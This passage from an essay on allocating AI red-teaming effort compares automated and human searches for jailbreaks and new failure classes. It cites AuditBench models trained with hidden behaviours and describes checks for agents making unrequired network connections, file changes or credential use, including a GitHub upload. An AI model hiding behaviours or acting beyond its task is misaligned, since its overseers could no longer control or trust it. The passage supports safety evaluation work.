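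In a test on past discoveries, a new human team also wouldn't be a fair comparison, because people can't forget what they have learned since the cutoff date. And the builders of an automated system can pass on their knowledge through its design, as Fuzzilicon's builders did when they set it up to look for speculation in microcode. Unpublished discoveries, like the technique Kettle used to test language models, avoid leakage, but few researchers have enough of them for a large test.

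Matching a report to a later discovery also needs human judgement. *HindSight* counts two texts as a match if their similarity score is high enough, which has the same weakness as measuring an attack's novelty by distance. People and machines can agree well on known categories. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, a language model and the first author labelled the same 300 attacks, with agreement scores of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. But the author had helped design the categories, and deciding that an attack fits none of them is harder.

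The judges could apply the rule for new classes in reverse, asking whether a competent tester who had read only the sealed report would have known what to try to find the later class. The organisers should first rewrite all the reports in one style, because judges may recognise a language model's prose. At least three judges should then decide separately.

Planting failures in models gives a faster test, with no 18-month wait. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI investigator has to identify the behaviour by questioning the model. Researchers know the right answer for each model because they planted the behaviour. But they could plant only behaviours they had already thought of, so the results are stronger evidence about how well a system finds hidden examples than about how well it discovers new classes of failure.

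### Dividing the effort

If the predictions hold, automation should do most of the searching for known classes of failure, and its operators should count different techniques instead of successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis tested the trade-off between success rate and variety on Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts per scenario. Their tool broke 67.0% of scenarios when it kept reworking one strong attack, but it used only 20 of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy. When it tried every kind of attack in turn, it broke 42.9% of scenarios and used 31 techniques. Reworking one strong attack better estimates how easily an attacker can succeed, but developers can learn more from the broader search. They recommend that benchmarks publish which techniques they include, that researchers report results for each class, and that red teams report how many techniques worked.

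If AI red-teaming has the same diminishing returns that Böhme and Falk found in fuzzing, a developer should move money elsewhere once several rounds of searching produce no new technique.

General oracles are a good use of some of this effort. A tester of AI agents could flag any network connection, file change or use of a credential that the task doesn't require, much as Zalewski watched bash for stray files and processes. Such a check might have caught the GitHub upload even if nobody had predicted it. Sheahan's judges do something similar for conversations. These checks will raise false alarms, which people will need time to examine.

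That time may be hard to find. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who test generative AI. They rarely used research on users to decide what to look for, and they often tested just before release. If users are a main source of new failures, this is a poor arrangement. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. The interviews predate the strongest automated attackers, so the distrust may have eased.

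Published guidance supports keeping some of the work open-ended but is less useful for deciding how much. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a sample safety framework based on the European Union's code of practice. The framework calls for "open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors and properties" as part of evaluation. Another METR sample has separate sections for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and what to do with the findings. OpenAI recommends combining pre-release tests with limited, closely monitored use, and says that tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour.

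Companies are also paying for outside help. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models. Jailbreaking is a known class of failure, and automated attackers can now do much of the work of finding jailbreaks. If the pattern holds, a prize for the best explanation of an unfamiliar failure would make better use of people.

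The right split will vary by developer. A company with a new kind of product has few known classes of failure to search and should put more people on reports from early users, while one updating an established chatbot can automate more. Either could record how it learned of each new class and what each method cost, and adjust its spending every few months.
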